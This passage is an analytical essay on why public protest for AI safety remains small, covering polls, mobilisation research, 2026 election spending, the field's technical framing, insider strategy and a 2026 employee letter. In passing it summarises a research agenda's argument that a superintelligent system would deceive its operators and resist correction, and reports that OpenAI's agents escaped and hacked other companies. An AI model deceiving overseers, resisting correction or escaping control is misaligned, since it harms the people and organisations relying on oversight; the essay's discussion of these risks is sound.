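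The time frame probably explains why AI ranks second on AXA's list while very few people name it in Gallup's poll. Gallup asks about the most important problem today, while AXA asks about the coming decade. Someone who cannot pay this month's rent but expects AI to do great damage by 2035 could consistently name AI to AXA and not to Gallup.

AXA's results also give little evidence that people fear a catastrophe. Infobae reports that among those who chose AI as a top risk, 34% of both the experts and the public gave human rights, bias and the misuse of data as the reason. Jobs came next, cited by 28% of the experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. The first reason belongs to AI ethics, and a respondent could worry about all three without having any interest in a march about losing control of superintelligence.

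### How sympathy shrinks to attendance

Even when a demand has strong support, few of its supporters march for it. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured this gap in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), a study of the peace demonstration in The Hague on 29 October 1983. About 550,000 people protested there against plans to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The two researchers interviewed people in one Dutch community by telephone before and after the demonstration.

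They divided the path to attending a demonstration into four steps. A person has to sympathise with its aims, be reached by the campaign through a leaflet, a friend or a local group, want to go, and overcome obstacles such as illness or a shift at work. The table shows the share of the community left after each step, and how much of the 70% who told AXA in 2023 that AI research should be interrupted would be left if the same rates of loss applied.

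| Step | Dutch community, 1983 | Kept from the step before | AXA's public, 2023, at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the aim | 74% | | 70% |
| The campaign reached them | 59% | 80% | 56% |
| Wanted to go | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| Went | 4% | 40% | 4% |

The biggest loss by far came at the third step, where about five in six of the sympathisers whom the peace campaign reached did not want to go. Klandermans had introduced the terms "consensus mobilisation" and "action mobilisation" in 1984, and Benford and Snow took them up from him. In these terms, consensus mobilisation succeeded with three-quarters of the community and action mobilisation with one person in twenty-five, even though the demonstration was one of the largest in Dutch history.

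Four percent of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would be about two million people marching for a pause. The London march of February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak.

The figure of two million is unreliable as a forecast. Klandermans and Oegema interviewed only a little over a hundred people, so their 4% represents four or five people, although the turnout of 550,000 was close to 4% of the Dutch population, which suggests that the 4% is roughly right. AXA's 70% is an average over several countries, and Britons may have answered differently. Agreeing with a pollster about a pause takes no effort, and many of those who agreed had probably never thought about it, whereas the Dutch had argued about the missiles for years.

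More importantly, the rates come from a movement at its height. Churches, trade unions, political parties and local peace groups passed on the invitation to The Hague, which is how it reached four-fifths of the sympathisers. PauseAI has no such network. In the Dutch community, about one in fifteen of the sympathisers whom the campaign reached went, and at that rate 300 marchers would require only about 4,400 people who favoured a pause and had heard about the march. PauseAI and its partner quite possibly reached no more than that, but they may also have reached a hundred thousand such people, almost all of whom preferred to stay at home.

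If hardly anyone heard about the march, the movement needs organisers and allies with members of their own. If many people heard about it and were unmoved, the movement needs to give them better reasons to come, and experiments that vary the message would be of much use only in this case. Interviews before and after an AI march, on the Dutch model, could show which is the case.

### Election money and the midterm results

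Public opinion can also matter without protests, if politicians fear the voters who hold it. The AI industry tried to make politicians fear its election spending too. In August 2025 it launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and it wanted light federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured stricter rules. About half of the $80 million that Public First had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

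The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI regulation law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and in June he lost. This was the industry's best-known victory, but its side spent less, so money alone can hardly have decided the race. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees objected so strongly afterward that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

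*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of federal spending records that Matt Sledge of The Intercept published on 29 October 2026. The two biggest AI networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge argues that the industry "dramatically throttled back" once it saw how the public felt about data centers and AI. If he is right, public opinion limited the industry's spending even though voters ranked AI near the bottom of their priorities.

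This may not be the whole story. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both Leading the Future and Public First largely withdrew from direct support for candidates in the general election, yet Public First had no reason to hide its support, since the public agreed with it. Leading the Future also had a tactical reason to spend early. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that it believed money did more in primaries to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Leading the Future did not withdraw completely, either. It and a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat that her party had expected to hold.

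Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, as did ten of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future raised its success rate by choosing safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation, citing WIRED. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written two of the most far-reaching state laws on AI. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, over a hundred times what PauseAI has had in three years. AI safety thus influenced this election without a mass membership, but it depended on a few rich backers, one of them an AI company.

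Voters gave their clearest verdict on data centers. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills, and Democrats who had campaigned on the issue won in Texas and Ohio. It is uncertain how much the issue helped Democrats win Congress. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their own communities. Opponents were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But President Trump had strongly supported data centers, so some people may have turned against them because they already disliked him. In July, 42% of registered voters regarded their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach,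 economy is front and center* (2026).

The August survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Thirteen per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. One of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment, which is close to what PauseAI asks for. The others may want that too, or may simply dislike technology companies.

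Human extinction came up in the campaign when Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won re-election decisively, spoke of tech titans who build bunkers while warning that their own creation could end humanity. The line was effective against unpopular billionaires, but voters could applaud it without believing the warning.

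## The view that AI risk was presented as a technical problem

Most people who sympathise with a campaign do not want to march for it, and Campos and Schiff suggest why this might be especially true of AI safety. The field's founders thought the danger could affect everyone, but they presented it mainly as a set of problems for researchers to solve. If the remedy is advanced computer science, the work falls to computer scientists and the public has nothing to do. People can eat less meat to help animals, recycle at work to help the environment, or join a protest for either cause, but none of these acts helps to solve a research problem. The field also did not take its concerns to the public as the other movements had, so AI risk ranked low among public issues until ChatGPT appeared.

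The argument relies on a contrast with climate and animal welfare, which Campos and Schiff believe campaigners framed as social problems from early on. That history is open to question, but those causes do give supporters more to do and make results easier to see. Environmentalists can measure wildlife diversity, water quality and carbon dioxide emissions. Campos and Schiff mention these measures because AI safety's funders have nothing similar, but ordinary supporters have the same difficulty. Nobody can estimate how much a letter to a senator reduces the risk of extinction the way a household can estimate how much carbon it saves by selling its car.

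### The framing in the early research agendas

The clearest example of the technical framing is *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which set out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky founded. The paper argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist their attempts to correct it. Readers have reason to fear such a system, but nobody to be angry with, because it need not be malicious and its programmers may have good intentions.

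Soares and Fallenstein propose theoretical research as the remedy. They ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. They divide these problems into six research topics, including decision theory. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, against an exact copy of itself. The copy will do whatever the program does, so the program would do best to cooperate. Under standard causal reasoning, the copy's move is fixed, so the program should betray it. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that avoids this mistake, because real systems will face others that can predict their behaviour.

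Few people could contribute to such a theory, and many would struggle to see its connection with human survival. Soares and Fallenstein explain the connection with an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon supplied the concept Poe had lacked by describing an ideal solution that searches a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein argue that general intelligence still needs concepts of this kind, and that where mistakes can cost lives, researchers should develop the theory before anyone builds the machine.

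The MIRI agenda appeals to very high stakes and the prospect of useful work. It selects problems that researchers can make progress on now and that ordinary AI research would neglect, and in one heading it praises topics that are "Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". These are good reasons for a researcher to choose a topic, but a lack of other participants is an unusual reason to join a movement, since people usually join a march because they expect others to be there. Campos and Schiff describe the reasoning behind the preference for uncrowded topics, which is common among effective altruists: if ten other teams are working on Alice's problem, her own work may add little. By the same reasoning, the ten-thousandth marcher adds almost nothing. The nuclear campaigners of the 1980s told one another that the threat was severe and that action could work. The MIRI agenda gives any reader reason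 to think the threat is severe, but it gives only specialists reason to think their action could work.

It may be unfair to expect a research agenda to address the public. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on an effective altruist forum, explains that the paper is mainly for a technical audience, including AI scientists. Cancer researchers also write papers that few patients can read, yet cancer charities have many volunteers. The agenda therefore supports Campos and Schiff's view only if the field offered the public little else.

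*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) used the much less alarming language of "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results when designers choose the wrong objective, train a system carelessly or make other machine-learning errors. One example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, economics and policy, but set it aside to concentrate on five technical problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) points out that the earlier paper classifies problems by where the technical design process went wrong. That scheme has no obvious place for a harm that began with an executive's decision to release a product too early, which is the kind of harm people protest against.

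Campos and Schiff credit the 2016 paper with helping to bring AI safety into mainstream academia. In Benford and Snow's terms, the paper successfully framed the problem for machine learning researchers. It gave them a diagnosis they could accept without believing in superintelligence, and experiments they could start immediately.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, complicates the account because it also studied politics. In 2018 it published Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which deals with international competition and the institutions that might manage advanced AI. The agenda frames the problem as social, but the work it proposes is still research. A citizen who could not help with decision theory could not do much about Dafoe's questions either. The assumption that the next step was always more research may have excluded the public more than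 the technical content did.

Campos and Schiff's textual evidence for the framing is rather weak. They quote a 2017 overview of the field by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on existential risk, who wrote that much work had turned the founders' questions into "crisp technical research problems that can be worked on today". But he was describing technical research, which people in any field would describe in technical terms. Campos and Schiff also cite the overview when they mention the field's growing interest in AI governance.

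There is better evidence that the technical emphasis has lasted. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of these safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Part of this difference is due to Silva and Oduro defining AI ethics as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. Most of the conferences were also technical, so governance research was unlikely to appear there. Even so, an outsider who looked up the field's conference papers in 2025 would have found little about how AI affects people like them.

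### A closed community of experts

Other critics have called the field too narrow without trying to explain the size of its marches. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the institutions and people around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Campos and Schiff also cite them for the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

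Lazar and Nelson want better research, which need not involve the public, since a field that includes lawyers and sociologists could be as closed to outsiders as one made up only of engineers. Their approach might still make outsiders more welcome. A report by Stanford Ethics in Society on a workshop that Lazar helped to organise calls community advocacy groups a "notable omission" from much AI safety work, though it leaves open what they should do. Not everyone wants the field to broaden in this way. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund complains that people are confusing the survival of civilisation with the diversity of the faces in AI-generated pictures. These are different problems, but people can work on both, and a movement that wants many supporters can hardly require them all to have the same main worry.

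*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, gives a more detailed account. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and examines four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads papers on how to make the models safer.

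The student's story suggests a correction to Campos and Schiff. AI safety did give its sympathisers something to do, which was to change careers, and worked hard to help them do so. But unlike a march, which anyone can join, this was open only to people with the right abilities, and many of them have not found a place. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, making it nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

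The technical framing does not easily explain why the community also kept its distance from other experts. If that framing by itself drew experts in and kept the public out, academic computer scientists should have joined much sooner. Transformer describes a "parallel universe" of research outside the universities, where people publish on their own forums and often know one another socially. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual conferences and journals. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Most academics, in turn, regarded the field as "very fringe" until recently. Transformer reports that 17 prominent AI safety experts, surveyed in about 2024 about their community's mistakes, complained mainly that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too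 insular.

### Whether the public lacked a warning or a role

Campos and Schiff's claim that nobody promoted these concerns to the public needs qualifying. *Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* bestseller in 2014, so many lay people heard the warning long before ChatGPT. No protest movement followed for almost nine years. This supports the part of the argument about remedies, because the book gave its readers very little to do about the dangers it described. Its last chapter recommends more analysis and a base of support for that work. The book also helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, which added to the number of companies building AI.

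The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. Its letter of March 2023 instead called for a pause, and drew more than 30,000 signatures. PauseAI held its first protest two months later. At about the same time, John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI, read a *Time* article by Yudkowsky predicting that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. He thinks the main task is "persuading people that they can make a difference", which is close to Campos and Schiff's diagnosis.

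Lay people began to take part at about the time prominent people started to demand a halt as well as more research. But ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier and would probably have drawn attention to any letter about AI, so the effect of the demand is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT's release.

It is also doubtful that the public has nothing to do when only experts can solve a problem. The American charity now called the March of Dimes collected small donations for polio from millions of people, hardly any of whom could have helped in a laboratory, and paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In 1988 the AIDS campaigners of ACT UP surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Both campaigns needed scientists to find a remedy, but other people could pay for the research or put pressure on the officials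 who controlled its results. Polio and AIDS had visible victims, which must have helped enormously, but both cases show that the public can have a role even when the remedy is technical.

PauseAI's central demand also rests on a technical claim. The group wants a halt until people know how to build powerful AI safely, which assumes that they don't yet know how. Someone who accepts MIRI's diagnosis has a strong reason to protest. A speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that no company has enough incentive to pay for safety because it is expensive and benefits everyone. This diagnosis leads even more directly to politics, since a voter who believes it can ask for regulation without understanding how the systems work.

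The weakest part of Campos and Schiff's argument is the role it gives to salience, since climate change also ranked low in salience when New York held its huge march in 2014. The framing of AI risk also changed in 2023, yet marches more than three years later still drew only hundreds of people. A defender could reply that a movement needs local groups, membership lists and experienced organisers, and that the field had none of these after two decades of looking for researchers. If so, the early framing did harm mainly by directing money and effort towards research, and better messaging cannot quickly undo that.

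### Framing or founders

Perhaps the framing had little effect of its own, and both the framing and the movement's small size resulted from who the founders were. They met on mailing lists about transhumanism, which looks forward to a "post-human" future, and Yudkowsky set up his institute to hasten AGI. Campos and Schiff report that he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. The movement's founders had no experience of organising the public and did not want to treat AI companies as enemies. Even if they had described AI risk as a social problem, they would probably have written books and held seminars about it rather than campaigned publicly. Campos and Schiff partly concede this by suggesting that the technical view may have come from the field's origins in elite research circles.

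The best reply is that the founders had substantive reasons for a technical framing, and their backgrounds did not dictate it. Bostrom is a philosopher, and only a minority of the people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research. The founders believed that aligning AGI with human values was extremely difficult and that AI progress might accelerate very suddenly. If so, someone has to find the solution in advance, which a mass movement cannot do.

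However, the people who became influential after 2015, such as Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, rejected both beliefs. They thought the problem was easier and progress would be more gradual, but they also made technical research their priority. Since the two groups chose the same kind of remedy despite disagreeing about the danger, their beliefs about the danger are unlikely to fully explain the choice. Their shared background is a more likely explanation, because both groups consisted largely of people who enjoyed hard intellectual problems and knew others who did.

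The founders' character probably explains why AI risk was first presented as a technical problem. That framing then determined whom the field recruited, and by 2025 more than half of its full-time workers did technical research. People hired to do research are likely to see more research as the natural next step, whatever the founders were like.

Nate Soares's career counts against both explanations in their simplest forms. He co-wrote the MIRI agenda in 2014 and is now the institute's president. He later wrote a book for the general public with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in March 2026 he spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco. His background had not prevented him from changing his approach, but the crowd he spoke to was still small.

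## The view that the field chose insiders over the public

The public had little role in AI safety partly because the field's leaders preferred it that way. Transformer describes how researchers, executives and the policymakers they knew discussed the danger mostly among themselves, and excluded the public "by design". On this view, the field tried to persuade a small number of powerful people rather than build a mass movement, and saw the lack of one as an acceptable drawback or even an advantage.

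There is plenty of evidence that the field preferred insiders to the public. The effect of this preference on the size of marches is harder to establish, because anyone could hold one without the field's permission. But the people who preferred insiders also controlled most of the money and expertise that an early protest group could have used, so their choice probably limited what others could do.

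### Reasons for avoiding the public

Many insiders feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were wealthy and well-connected technologists, the people an insider strategy tries to reach, so keeping the public out would hardly have prevented the company's founding.

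They also worried that campaigning would harm the more careful companies. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander opened a post with *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an imaginary world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one community and go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked this way. Katja Grace, a researcher, summarised his reasons for not trying to slow AI down in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. The first was "Do you want to lose an arms race?" On this argument, a campaign by safety advocates would mainly slow progress in the United States, and their criticism would "mostly discourage the most friendly and careful AI capabilities companies", leaving the reckless ones to win the race. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to avoid criticising the companies that listen to safety advocates, which are also the ones that advocates could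 most easily embarrass.

Another fear was that AI would become a partisan issue and that nothing would then get done. Campaigners share this fear. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate change had become polarised in America and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". Fear of polarisation is therefore a reason to choose words carefully, but it evidently doesn't have to stop people from protesting.

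Some insiders doubted that the public could understand the subject well enough. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, predicted that passionate people with a "really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding" of the issue would take over any alliance with other opponents of AI. He gave the water use of data centers as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks technical and policy people underestimate the public, and says some of them are "very rude and dismissive, frankly".

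Finally, many believed that a few companies would decide the outcome. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, condemned the hope of solving the problem through "elite shady back-room deals". A reader who disliked that description said that safety advocates wanted to "influence decisions at companies that will build the first AGI". Both were describing much the same plan, which makes sense if the companies will listen even when doing so would cost them money.

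These reasons make the strategy sound more deliberate than it probably was. The 17 experts' complaints about theory and insularity come from Euan McLean's interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* lists their other criticisms, and three of the experts said that the field had underestimated both public support and policy. For a long time most people in AI safety had considered governance a dead end, which one interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, attributed to a general mistrust of governments. They were therefore neglecting both officials and the public, not choosing one over the other. Grace also found a notable lack of interest in slowing AI down in her part of the field as late as December 2022, according to AI Impacts.

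Safety researchers and AI developers shared hopes as well as a tactical alliance. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a response to Alexander, points out that both groups hoped for a technological utopia and regarded AI as the best way to reach it. If so, many safety researchers would have been reluctant to picket an AI company even without a theory about arms races.

### What the insiders won and lost

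The strategy produced results that no AI march has matched. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Britain created a state institute that hired technical staff from leading companies to test AI models, and other countries set up similar ones. Transformer also credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with getting transparency rules and red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) into the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Researchers inside the companies won computing power for safety work.

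Much of this did not last. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That year the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, though they continued to test models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

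These gains would probably have been fragile even with a public movement behind them, because a mass movement cannot stop a new president from cancelling his predecessor's policies. The United States has twice withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, despite some of the largest marches in history.

It can sometimes make cancelling them harder, and AI policy has one relevant case. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who opposes building a movement, attributes the result to popular opposition that politicians believed was genuine. Without that opposition, insiders might well have lost the vote.

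### Ties to companies and donors

Three of McLean's 17 interviewees complained that AI safety was too cozy with the big AI companies, and five thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. These counts are minimums, because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone, and the sample is too small to show what the field as a whole believes. Still, some prominent insiders had doubts about the companies or the field's closeness to them. One of these insiders, Daniel Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

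The ties made confrontation risky for individuals. Many safety researchers worked for the companies, and some had signed contracts that limited what they could say about a former employer, in some cases for life. OpenAI released most of its former staff from such terms in 2024, after journalists exposed the terms. A researcher who joined a picket could still lose colleagues, her career and influence over the systems she was worried about.

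Funders had ties as well. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its announcement disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, shared a house with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Campos and Schiff report that critics say the grant helped OpenAI to succeed and so accelerated AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over the company's approach to safety. This defence works only if the foundation and OpenAI keep talking, and paying for protests outside the company's offices would have put that at risk.

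Campos and Schiff suggest that such ties may make it harder for the field to fund work that seems too hostile to AI leaders. They describe a potential conflict of interest but document no case of a funder rejecting a protest group for this reason. A funder might also reject one because it honestly thinks protest does little good. But when one foundation provides much of a field's money, a rejection for either reason has nearly the same effect, because the group has few other places to apply.

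### The employee letter of July 2026

The largest collective action by AI insiders so far is the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). That is more than four times the peak crowd at the London march in February.

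The researcher Andrew Trask made a rough count on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces his results.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

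The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, because no company could credibly slow down alone.

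OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it carried little of the usual risk of workplace protest. Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and then announce that it could make commuting much better. Zvi agrees that the wording is soft but defends it as necessary to get so many prominent names. His defense is a fair description of what insiders can do at scale, which is to assemble an impressive list of people behind a demand that their employers already accept.

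The letter quickly attracted political support. On 4 August the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for mandatory rules, going further than the signatories had. But the letter also benefited from its timing. OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its escaped agents had hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Without the breach, fewer employees might have signed the letter and fewer politicians might have noticed it.

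### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht's September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, is the most developed defence of staying away from mass politics. Leicht argues that a popular movement would damage both the expert advocacy and the public support that AI safety already has.

Leicht begins with policy. People join a movement for specific demands and judge its success by them, so changing those demands can feel like betrayal and split the movement. Yet nobody knows much about which AI policies will ultimately be useful, and the answer changes with the technology. A movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations for training a model, would have an unworkable demand today. Current proposals such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections are more flexible but too modest to excite a crowd. Leicht contrasts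 AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy but could not easily move them to another cause afterwards.

A movement could survive changes of policy if its members had another way to see progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because they can always count deaths. AI safety campaigners have no similar way to measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might even be harmful, such as a company keeping an advanced model for internal use instead of releasing it.

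In Leicht's view, complicated arguments about losing control of AI have not produced a political platform, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies. Leicht expects the movement to shift towards those complaints if its leaders cannot say clearly what members should do about catastrophic risk. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that respond to "people want AI regulation" but do nothing about catastrophe.

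His last objection is that donor-funded activism could damage credibility. A politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about what they indicate about wider public opinion. If the politician learns that AI safety donors recruited and paid the activists, he or she may dismiss them, along with people who wrote on their own initiative. Experts would also lose credibility, because most people know so little about AI safety that they would judge all of it by the most visible protesters. He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

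### Replies to Leicht

The objection about changing demands applies best to detailed policies. PauseAI's central demand has barely changed since 2023 because it does not depend on a particular model or amount of computing power. The group regards a pause as a tool and says it would support a better one if it appeared. Leicht would presumably doubt that thousands of members could change course so easily, and no AI group has yet had to try. But a movement may not need to have the right policy before it starts. Transformer quotes Erik Hoel, who wrote in 2023 that the right response to climate change in 1970 was activism, even without a foolproof plan.

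Campaigners cannot measure the risk of extinction, but a movement can grow without measurable success. The climate marches grew even though global carbon emissions were higher in 2019 than in 2014. Campaigners can also choose demands whose success anyone can see, such as the public promises that Stop the AI Race wants from laboratory heads, even if such promises might not make anybody safer.

Capture is a more serious problem. PauseAI tries to prevent it by requiring its national groups to follow a common charter and code of conduct, and the central body can withdraw their right to use the name. De Simone says that the separate American organisation welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its solutions. These rules can control a group's own message, but not the messages of everyone who marches with it. The London march in February already included both supporters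 of a pause and people worried about copyright, and Pull the Plug's sign-up form for its December march doesn't mention extinction. Leicht's prediction seems fairly accurate so far, though those marchers might never have joined a march about extinction alone.

Leicht's own proposal has the same credibility problem. If safety donors pay for groups that campaign about art or children, while hoping to prevent a catastrophe, opponents will have better grounds for calling those groups a front than they would have against PauseAI, which states its aim openly. Staying small has evidently not protected the field from this accusation, which industry figures have made anyway. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risk as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money".

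Other critics think Leicht underestimates the downsides of staying out of politics. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, calls his view a kind of "anti-politics". McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI either way, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. A 2025 report by Social Change Lab described most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Rogers, who co-wrote it, recommends the variety of the climate movement, in which some groups try to change public opinion while others lobby, buy shares or support candidates. She adds that this works because the climate groups agree on one overall goal, which opponents of AI do not.

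Elmore suspects that the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky, kept others out on purpose because they wanted to work only with people who saw things their way. She also thinks they were inclined to believe that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world. She has said that her group's protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, large protests will have to draw their participants from outside the field.

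Insider and public campaigns can also support each other. Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British branch points to the campaigners against the slave trade, who lobbied Parliament and won over the public at the same time. They founded their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. That was quick for such a cause, but many people in AI safety do not expect to have twenty years.

### Whether radicals help or harm moderates

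Leicht accepts that radical protesters can help moderate groups when the public can clearly tell them apart. He doubts that the public could do so in AI safety, where the two might share funders. Experiments support at least his first claim. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. In each, participants read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the researchers varied how radical the other group was.

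Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical aims. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison, so participants identified with them more. But such tactics tend to reduce support for the radicals themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six earlier experiments with 3,399 participants, in which people gave less support to movements whose protesters used more extreme methods.

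Reading a description of a protest is very different from being delayed by one. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, which opposed new fossil fuel projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024) used YouGov surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have moved closer to Friends of the Earth.

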